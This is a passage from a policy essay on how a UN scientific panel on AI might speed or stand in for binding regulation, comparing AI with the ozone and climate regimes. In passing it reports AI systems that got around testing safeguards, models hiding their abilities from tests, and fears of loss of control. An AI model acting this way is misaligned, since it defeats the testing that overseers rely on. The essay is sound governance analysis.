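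His proposal is partly compatible with the case for several panels. He writes that parallel efforts are usually useful, but that they can split a field into groups with different conclusions when the goal is to form a consensus. Governments could therefore have several reviews of the evidence but would want only one main process for settling what scientists agree on.

A conference seems well suited to narrow technical questions, such as whether a particular test can detect a model that is hiding its abilities. Researchers could settle such questions without diplomats, and a regulator would need the answers. Bommasani is less convincing about how the findings would lead to policy. He cites the Kyoto Protocol and the Paris Agreement as policies closely tied to IPCC reports, but the parties had decided to negotiate Kyoto before the 1995 report was finished, and the IPCC's government members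 took part in the assessments throughout. Officials would have no comparable role at NeurIPS, while AI companies would have a large one because they help fund the conference, employ many attendees and have staff among its leaders. Bommasani believes the conference could manage these conflicts of interest with rules like those it uses for reviewing papers.

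## Would a scientific panel speed up an AI regulator or take its place?

Some governments and researchers want an international AI regulator that could require companies to test dangerous systems and forbid them from building some systems. No such regulator exists, and the scientific panels on AI could make governments more willing to create one, but they could also let governments appear to act while delaying rules.

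### How a panel could speed up binding rules

Governments that distrust each other may find it easier to negotiate if they start from the same account of the danger. Guterres argued this at the Security Council on 24 November 2026. According to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026), he said that the UN panel gives every country the same evidence, and that governments should use it to agree on baselines for advanced systems and on ways to verify risks. Tony Oweke of the Council on Foreign Relations also thinks a panel that balances politics and science well can spur collective action, and cites climate and biodiversity as examples.

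Both examples are weaker than Oweke suggests, since governments accepted the panels' findings on both subjects without accepting binding limits to match. Unlike evidence about ozone, evidence about AI may also give governments a reason to resist limits. If the panel reported that the newest models could break into well-defended networks, American and Chinese officials would learn that the models were dangerous, but also that it would be dangerous to be without them. Shared facts would probably help more after an accident, when each government might suspect the other of hiding or exaggerating what happened.

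A panel could also train officials, which Jean Ripert thought was one of the IPCC's main contributions to the climate convention. The need for training is at least as great for AI. Amandeep Singh Gill, the UN envoy for digital technologies, says in Global Issues' *Bridgetown AI summit to tackle safety as risks outpace capacity to respond* (2026) that high-income countries have 500 incident response teams and low-income countries have six. Guterres has said that 111 of the countries at the July Global Dialogue had never taken part in any discussion on AI, according to allAfrica's *UN Chief Urges Talks On Global Ai Safety Framework* (2026).

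Government officials learned from the IPCC because they had to argue over its text and approve it, a role they don't have in the UN's AI panel. They might learn more from the international network of government institutes that test AI models, whose staff compare methods, though most of the network's members are rich countries.

A treaty that limits AI development also has to define which systems it covers, and a panel could help with that. Most proposals would use the amount of computation in training. As Scholefield and colleagues explain, more computation tends to produce more capable models, and it requires chips from a small number of suppliers, so inspectors could track it. The European Union's AI Act has a threshold of 10²⁵ operations. A treaty proposed by Tolga Bilge would let only a joint international laboratory build models above 10²³ operations and would ban any model above 2.5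 × 10²⁵. A company's model trained with 10²⁴ operations would therefore fall below the European threshold but be prohibited under Bilge's treaty.

Any such threshold needs regular revision, because better algorithms let companies reach the same capability with less computation. If the amount needed fell by two-thirds each year, a limit of 10²⁵ operations would have to drop to about 4 × 10²³ after three years to cover equally capable systems. One proposed treaty would have governments review the threshold at least once a year, and some researchers want a review every couple of months. A panel could supply the figures for these reviews, as the ozone panels did for the Montreal Protocol.

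It is hard to measure which AI systems are dangerous. The British government's AI institute has said that its tests cannot certify a system as safe, and Scholefield and colleagues call AI evaluation an immature science. They also cite the researcher Luca Righetti, who points out that a model that fails a test of dangerous biological knowledge is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still be unable to help anyone make a weapon. Righetti would start from evidence that would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and design tests from there. A panel could help by agreeing beforehand on what result would be alarming, because governments would then find it harder to dismiss that result.

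The UN panel's mandate does not let it propose a threshold. This may matter less than it seems, because the Dutch courts took an emissions target from a range in an IPCC report even though the IPCC had not recommended one.

Finally, a yearly report keeps the subject on governments' agenda. ITU's *Global Dialogue addresses AI risks and disparities*, an article by the UN's telecommunications agency, describes the panel's report as "vital groundwork" for the Global Dialogue in July, where ministers and experts discussed its findings. Parties to the Montreal Protocol also returned to the same subject every few years, but they had to decide whether to change the treaty's limits. Governments at the Global Dialogue do not have to decide anything, and they have discussed forests at the UN for decades under a similar arrangement.

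### How a panel could take the place of rules

A government that opposes regulation can always ask to wait for the next scientific report, as the United States did on climate in 1988. In 1955, when some countries wanted an immediate end to nuclear explosions, the UN General Assembly created a scientific committee on radiation, UNSCEAR. By the committee's own account, its founders proposed it to deflect that demand. Its 1958 and 1962 reports nevertheless became part of the scientific basis for the 1963 treaty banning nuclear tests in the atmosphere.

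At the Bridgetown summit on AI safety in November 2026, Barbados's prime minister, Mia Mottley, warned that "the horse has already bolted from the stables". Gill had said beforehand that "action must catch up with the analysis". Neither blamed the panel for delay. The United States has not used the panel as an excuse for delay either, since it voted against the panel's members and calls the project an overreach. The American agencies that supported a climate panel in 1986 in the hope of slowing a treaty did so when Mostafa Tolba was already pressing for a convention. If a binding AI treaty became a serious prospect, governments that now ignore or oppose the AI panel might insist on waiting for its advice.

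Governments and companies can also get credit for acting without accepting any rules. In November 2026, French president Emmanuel Macron persuaded several governments and AI companies to sign a declaration called the Paris Call. CeSIA, a French AI safety group, says the declaration lacks enforcement power (Stanciuc, *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*, 2026). In September, President Trump had gathered AI executives to sign an agreement mainly about self-regulation, according to The Brussels Times' *UN chief calls for independent oversight of AI risks* (2026).

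Defenders of voluntary pledges can reply that some pledges become stricter as the law does. Signatories of the Paris Call promise to comply with safety standards that national authorities set or recognize, so the pledge would require more of them if those authorities adopted demanding standards. The criticism also does not apply very directly to the panel. Voluntary declarations are more likely than the panel to take the place of regulation, because politicians get more credit for a signing ceremony than for a report by forty experts.

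Governments may also weaken what a panel says, a worry that Haas and Spencer Weart raised about the IPCC. Governments cannot edit the reports of the UN's AI panel, so dependence on companies is a more likely threat to their content. Oweke notes that industry pays for much of the research on AI, which tilts the field towards commercial uses and away from effects on society. A panel allowed to review only existing research will have little to report on questions that companies chose not to fund. Oweke adds that UN agencies compete for money and responsibility over AI, and sometimes interpret the rules in their own interest. Governments therefore wanted UN staff to give the panel only administrative help.

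The ban on recommendations could have a similar result, because the panel can describe the same danger every year without anyone having to respond. Haas's theory implies that the ban is a serious handicap, since experts without a common policy aim are not an epistemic community. But the ozone treaty's technical panel, which did not recommend policy either, had more influence than almost any other body of its kind. It reported to governments that had a legal duty to review the treaty's limits.

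### Differences between AI and the environmental cases

AI resembles ozone more than climate in how few companies make the key products, though the other comparisons are less encouraging. A small number of companies make the most advanced models, much as a few dozen made CFCs, so an AI regulator would not have to change how every household heats its home, as a climate regulator might.

| | CFCs | Carbon dioxide | Advanced AI |
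|---|---|---|---|
| Who would bear the cost of limits | A few industries | Every economy | A few companies, and countries that hope to lead |
| Substitutes | On sale within about a decade | Costly at first, cheaper later | None that can do the same work |
| Who holds the evidence of danger | Public scientists | Public scientists | Largely the companies |
| Military value | Small | Indirect | Large |

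The biggest obstacle to binding regulation is probably that the United States and China both expect to gain from leading in AI. In 1987 the United States would have benefited from controlling CFCs even if it had acted alone. With AI, a country that stops while its rival continues gives up the gains and still faces much of the danger.

Some invented figures show how this changes the value of scientific evidence. Suppose two countries each expect to gain $1 trillion by continuing to develop AI, and a disaster would cost each of them $50 trillion. Each puts the chance of disaster at 5 per cent if both continue, 4 per cent if it alone stops and 1 per cent if both stop. A country that stopped alone would reduce its expected loss by $0.5 trillion but give up $1 trillion. If both stopped, each would still give up $1 trillion but would reduce its expected loss by $2 trillion. Each country would therefore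 want a treaty but would not stop without one.

Suppose a panel convinces both governments that all these risks are twice as high. A country that stopped alone would then save $1 trillion, exactly what stopping would cost it, and any further increase in the estimated risks would make stopping alone worthwhile. Evidence about the size of the danger could therefore matter much more for AI than it did for the Kyoto Protocol, where officials could be certain about climate change and still expect to lose by joining. But a panel that only assesses research cannot tell either country whether the other has really stopped, so they would also need inspectors.

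Scholefield and colleagues write that experts disagree about how likely or how near a loss of control over AI is, though some think it could lead to human extinction. The Brussels Times reports that executives linked to Anthropic, OpenAI and SpaceX have urged a slowdown, while the heads of Nvidia and Meta want to continue at full speed. CFC producers were also divided in 1986, but DuPont, which broke with the others, expected to sell the substitutes.

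AI developers have no equivalent of the CFC replacements to sell. A less capable model is safer mainly because it does less, and the techniques for controlling more capable ones are unreliable. The British institute has warned of "significant limitations" in current safety methods and found no dependable proof that they would work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A cheap and dependable method of control would make an AI agreement easier to negotiate, as the CFC replacements did for ozone. A panel of engineers could help to find one, but Edward Parson's account of the ozone panel suggests that companies would share what they knew only if they expected binding rules.

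AI companies can currently decide what outsiders see. On 30 November the British MP Liam Byrne complained in a committee hearing that Anthropic had redacted much of what an outside evaluator had published about the company's use of AI to keep AI safe. Byrne published the exchange himself (Byrne 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). Some tests also require access to a model's internal workings, and Scholefield and colleagues cite a proposal that only public bodies with security clearance should run the most sensitive tests. A UN panel with members from dozens of countries would struggle to get that clearance.

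Military use makes AI even harder to regulate. Armies used halons to put out fires in tanks, but nobody expected a larger supply to win a war. Guterres told the Security Council that AI already shapes the selection of targets and that the line between civilian and military uses is blurring. His panel is limited to non-military AI, and the Bridgetown summit also excluded military uses. If a treaty did the same, a government could continue almost any project by moving it to the defense ministry. Covering military AI would require inspections in places where governments rarely admit inspectors. Governments have accepted similar inspections for nuclear material, but they were slow to do so.

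### AI laws made without a global panel

Binding rules on AI already exist, and legislators wrote the most important ones before any international assessment could have guided their work. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021. Legislators added rules for general-purpose models after ChatGPT appeared and settled the main terms in December 2023. The first, interim edition of the International AI Safety Report came out on 17 May 2024, the same day the Council of Europe adopted its framework convention on AI.

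Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations counts as posing a systemic risk unless its developer can show otherwise. The developer has to test it, reduce the risks and report serious incidents. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to evaluate such models itself, restrict their sale and fine a company up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

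The Act's preamble mentions "international approaches" that had identified dangers such as misuse and loss of control, but it does not cite an international assessment. The Act also creates its own scientific panel, so in this case the law came before the panel. The panel's independent experts advise the Commission's AI Office and can alert it if they suspect that a model poses a risk across the Union. The Office can then investigate.

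International assessment had more influence on how the EU AI Act works in practice, mostly through people who worked on both. Yoshua Bengio, who chairs the International AI Safety Report, also led one of the groups that drafted the European code of practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Companies can use the code to show that they comply with the Act.

In the United States, President Biden's executive order of October 2023 required developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Trump revoked it in January 2025. California's legislature passed a stricter bill in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it and asked a group of academics for advice. Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, one of the group's three leaders, had co-written the 2023 proposal for an IPCC-like panel on AI. The group reported in June 2025. California then passed a law requiring the largest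 developers to publish their safety plans and report critical incidents, and New York adopted a similar law in December 2025.

The California law's opening findings refer to the state's own expert group, which had used the International AI Safety Report as a source. The international assessment therefore reached the law indirectly. A panel may have this sort of influence fairly often, and anyone who searches only the text of a law for citations will miss it.

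These laws are an exception to the weak version of the claim about consensus, at least for rules within a country or a bloc. But they mostly require companies to test, plan and report, and legislators can agree on such duties while disagreeing about how dangerous AI is. None limits how capable an AI system can be. The European thresholds and fines also apply to foreign companies that want to sell in Europe, which gives the Act some of the effect of an international rule. Macron wants to extend this approach, and told the Bridgetown summit by video that access to markets should depend on accepting the Paris Call's principles. Mottley wanted buyers to be able to cut off a model in an emergency, and said this had to be "a condition of the sale".

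### What prompted the initiatives of late 2026

Politicians paid far more attention to AI in the second half of 2026. Gill counted 135 leaders who raised concerns about it during the General Assembly's high-level week in September, compared with three in 2017. The UN panel had published its preliminary report in July, so the timing is consistent with the panel's science having prompted the political attention, but the reasons governments gave fit that explanation less well.

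| Initiative | Main reasons given | Use of the UN panel's work | Legal force sought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models, September | AI systems that got around safeguards | Published on the same day as the panel's first brief | Mandatory testing |
| Paris Call, November | Earlier meetings and commitments | None mentioned | None |
| Guterres's proposed framework, November | Developers' warnings, cyberattacks, unexpected behavior by AI | A source of common evidence | "Not a treaty" |
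| British proposal for the G20, November | Advice from a national institute, talks with companies, a cyberattack | None in the announcement | Not yet clear |
| US-China talks, September and November | Not clear from public accounts | Not clear from public accounts | No written military commitment |

Norway and Finland organized the Call for Control, which goes further than the others. Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026) reports that leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission supported mandatory testing of the most advanced models and a possible international oversight body. By 20 November, 32 states had signed. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), the version published by the President of the Republic of Finland, begins with recent cases in which AI systems circumvented testing safeguards and exploited vulnerabilities. The UN panel's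 brief on that summer's breach by AI agents also came out on 21 September. The governments must have agreed on their text before then, so the brief cannot have prompted it, though both responded to the same kind of event.

Nine governments and nine companies, including Britain, Japan, Anthropic and OpenAI, had signed the Paris Call by the end of the first day. They want shared methods for evaluating models and faster warnings about "AI control incidents". The Call, as printed in the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026), traces its origins to earlier diplomacy, including the Call for Control and a Security Council meeting on 23 September. It mentions neither the UN panel nor the International AI Safety Report. Diplomats usually cite other diplomatic texts, so the panel may still have influenced them. The signatories also took up loss of control, one of the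 panel's main concerns, but by November AI companies had been discussing it publicly for months.

Guterres's position changed less than his reasons for it. At the Global Dialogue in July, he named the speed of AI development and the concentration of power over it as key points of the panel's report. He was already asking that month for common approaches to testing and risk management (Global Issues' *Guterres* (2026)). In September he cited the concerns of people who work on AI (AsiaOne's *UN chief urges global AI co-operation* (2026)). In Bridgetown in November he asked for much the same measures as in July, but his reasons were now developers' alarm, recent outages and cyberattacks, and systems that had behaved in ways their makers did not expect. He mentioned a new brief from the panel, but mainly for its findings on languages in which AI performs badly.

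The panel therefore probably helped Guterres decide what to ask for, while events gave him a better reason to ask soon. Some of those events are weak evidence about AI. The Associated Press article *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes* (2026) reported that officials and companies had found no sign that a cyberattack caused that month's technology outages. Gill said of the proposed framework, "It's not a treaty, it's not regulation," but described it as something on which countries could build their own safety institutions.

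The British proposal has the best-documented origins. In September, Prime Minister Andy Burnham said he would use Britain's 2027 G20 presidency to seek a global agreement on AI (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). On 30 November he presented four principles for it: human control, openness about risks, independent checks, and the use of AI for good. *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026), the announcement, gives his reasons. He had spoken with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, hackers had attacked the work and pensions ministry with what he suspected were AI tools, and the AI Security Institute (2026) had just written to him.

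The institute is a British government body that tests models for dangerous abilities. Burnham read parts of its letter to the committee on which Byrne sits. The institute's experts believed, "though remain highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to control it. They were equally unsure how far AI could go in building its successors without human help. Burnham acted on this advice without waiting for scientists to agree, much as American officials did with uncertain estimates of ozone loss. The letter was not Britain's original reason for wanting an agreement, since the plan was two months older. Byrne also said that the four principles echoed a report his committee had published two weeks earlier.

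Burnham faces mostly political obstacles. Enikos' *«Συμμαχία των Προθύμων» για το AI* (2026), a Greek account of Politico's reporting, lists American reservations, Chinese ambitions, pressure from technology companies and a tight timetable.

Meanwhile, the United States announced in September a dialogue with China's government and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026). After meeting Xi Jinping in Shenzhen in November, Trump said they had agreed that some "joint guardrails" were needed, but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke writes in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026). An American minister added that both leaders wanted humans involved in every military decision made with AI, although no written statement included this. The incident channel suggests that officials were worried about accidents.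 A promise about military decisions cannot have come from the UN panel's findings, because the panel is not allowed to study military AI.

AI incidents in 2026 had roughly the same effect as the ozone hole in 1985. They made the danger easy to picture and put pressure on governments before any international body had fully explained them. Haas expected officials to look for experts after a shock like this, and they did, but they turned to national institutes and AI companies. Those experts had tested or built the models, while the members of the UN panel had to work from published research. The comparison is a little unfair to the panel, which was only months old and has yet to publish its first full report.

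### Three ways to combine a panel and a regulator

Governments have so far put the panel first. This requires little of them and no agreement between the United States and China, and the panel can build a reputation before anyone has to rely on it. UNEP's assessment of mercury led to a treaty in this way, after eleven years and a change of American president. But nobody has to act on the panel's findings. An early sign of failure would be a meeting where governments accept a clear finding and only ask for more research on it. The second Global Dialogue, in May 2027, will be the first chance to look for this. Governments will have accepted the report without using it if the priorities they agree on there leave out safeguards for AI agents, which the panel considered urgent.

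Under another design, governments would create the regulator first and give it its own panel. Several proposals that Scholefield and colleagues review take this form, as does the treaty they recommend. That treaty would require audits of any model above a computation threshold and let a network of national AI institutes order a company to pause development. Robert Trager and others suggest an organization that would certify whether countries enforce international standards. Certified countries would restrict trade in AI products with uncertified ones, much as the Montreal Protocol restricted trade with countries that had not joined.

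The usual precedent is the International Atomic Energy Agency, which existed before governments gave it its most important task. They approved its statute in 1956 and expanded its mandate under the nuclear non-proliferation treaty of 1968. An AI regulator could likewise begin by collecting incident reports and enforce limits later.

The main advantage of this order is access to evidence, because a company that needed a regulator's approval would have to send people who could explain how its model worked, and the regulator's panel could learn from them. The methyl bromide exemptions show how this could go wrong. If companies sent lawyers and lobbyists instead of engineers, and most of their submissions asked for exemptions, the panel would soon know less than the people it was supposed to check. Governments would notice this within a year or two, well before the first serious failure of oversight.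 Governments would also have to persuade the United States and China to join, or at least to let inspectors in, which is much harder at the start than founding a panel. PauseAI, a campaign group, gives priority to these two countries for that reason, and some proposals suggest a treaty between two states as an easier first step.

Governments could also create the panel and the regulator together. José Jaime Villalobos and Matthijs Maas propose a framework convention that would list its future protocols from the start, set dates for negotiating them, and include an institution to verify compliance. Duties could be vague where knowledge or political will was lacking and precise elsewhere. A panel created by the same treaty would know which questions to answer and by when. For example, if governments had promised to negotiate a protocol on testing in 2029, the panel could spend 2028 comparing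 tests.

A single UN resolution created both the scientific panel on AI and the Global Dialogue, and when Guterres launched the Dialogue, he described policy, science and capacity as three pillars of one system. But the resolution set no date for a treaty.

The main risk of founding a scientific panel and an AI regulator at the same time is that a dispute over one will delay the other. Governments spent the first meeting of the UN's chemicals panel arguing over its rules of procedure, and a body with power over AI companies would give them more to argue about. If the panel continues to publish on time but the date for the first promised protocol passes without a draft, only the regulatory half of the arrangement has stalled.
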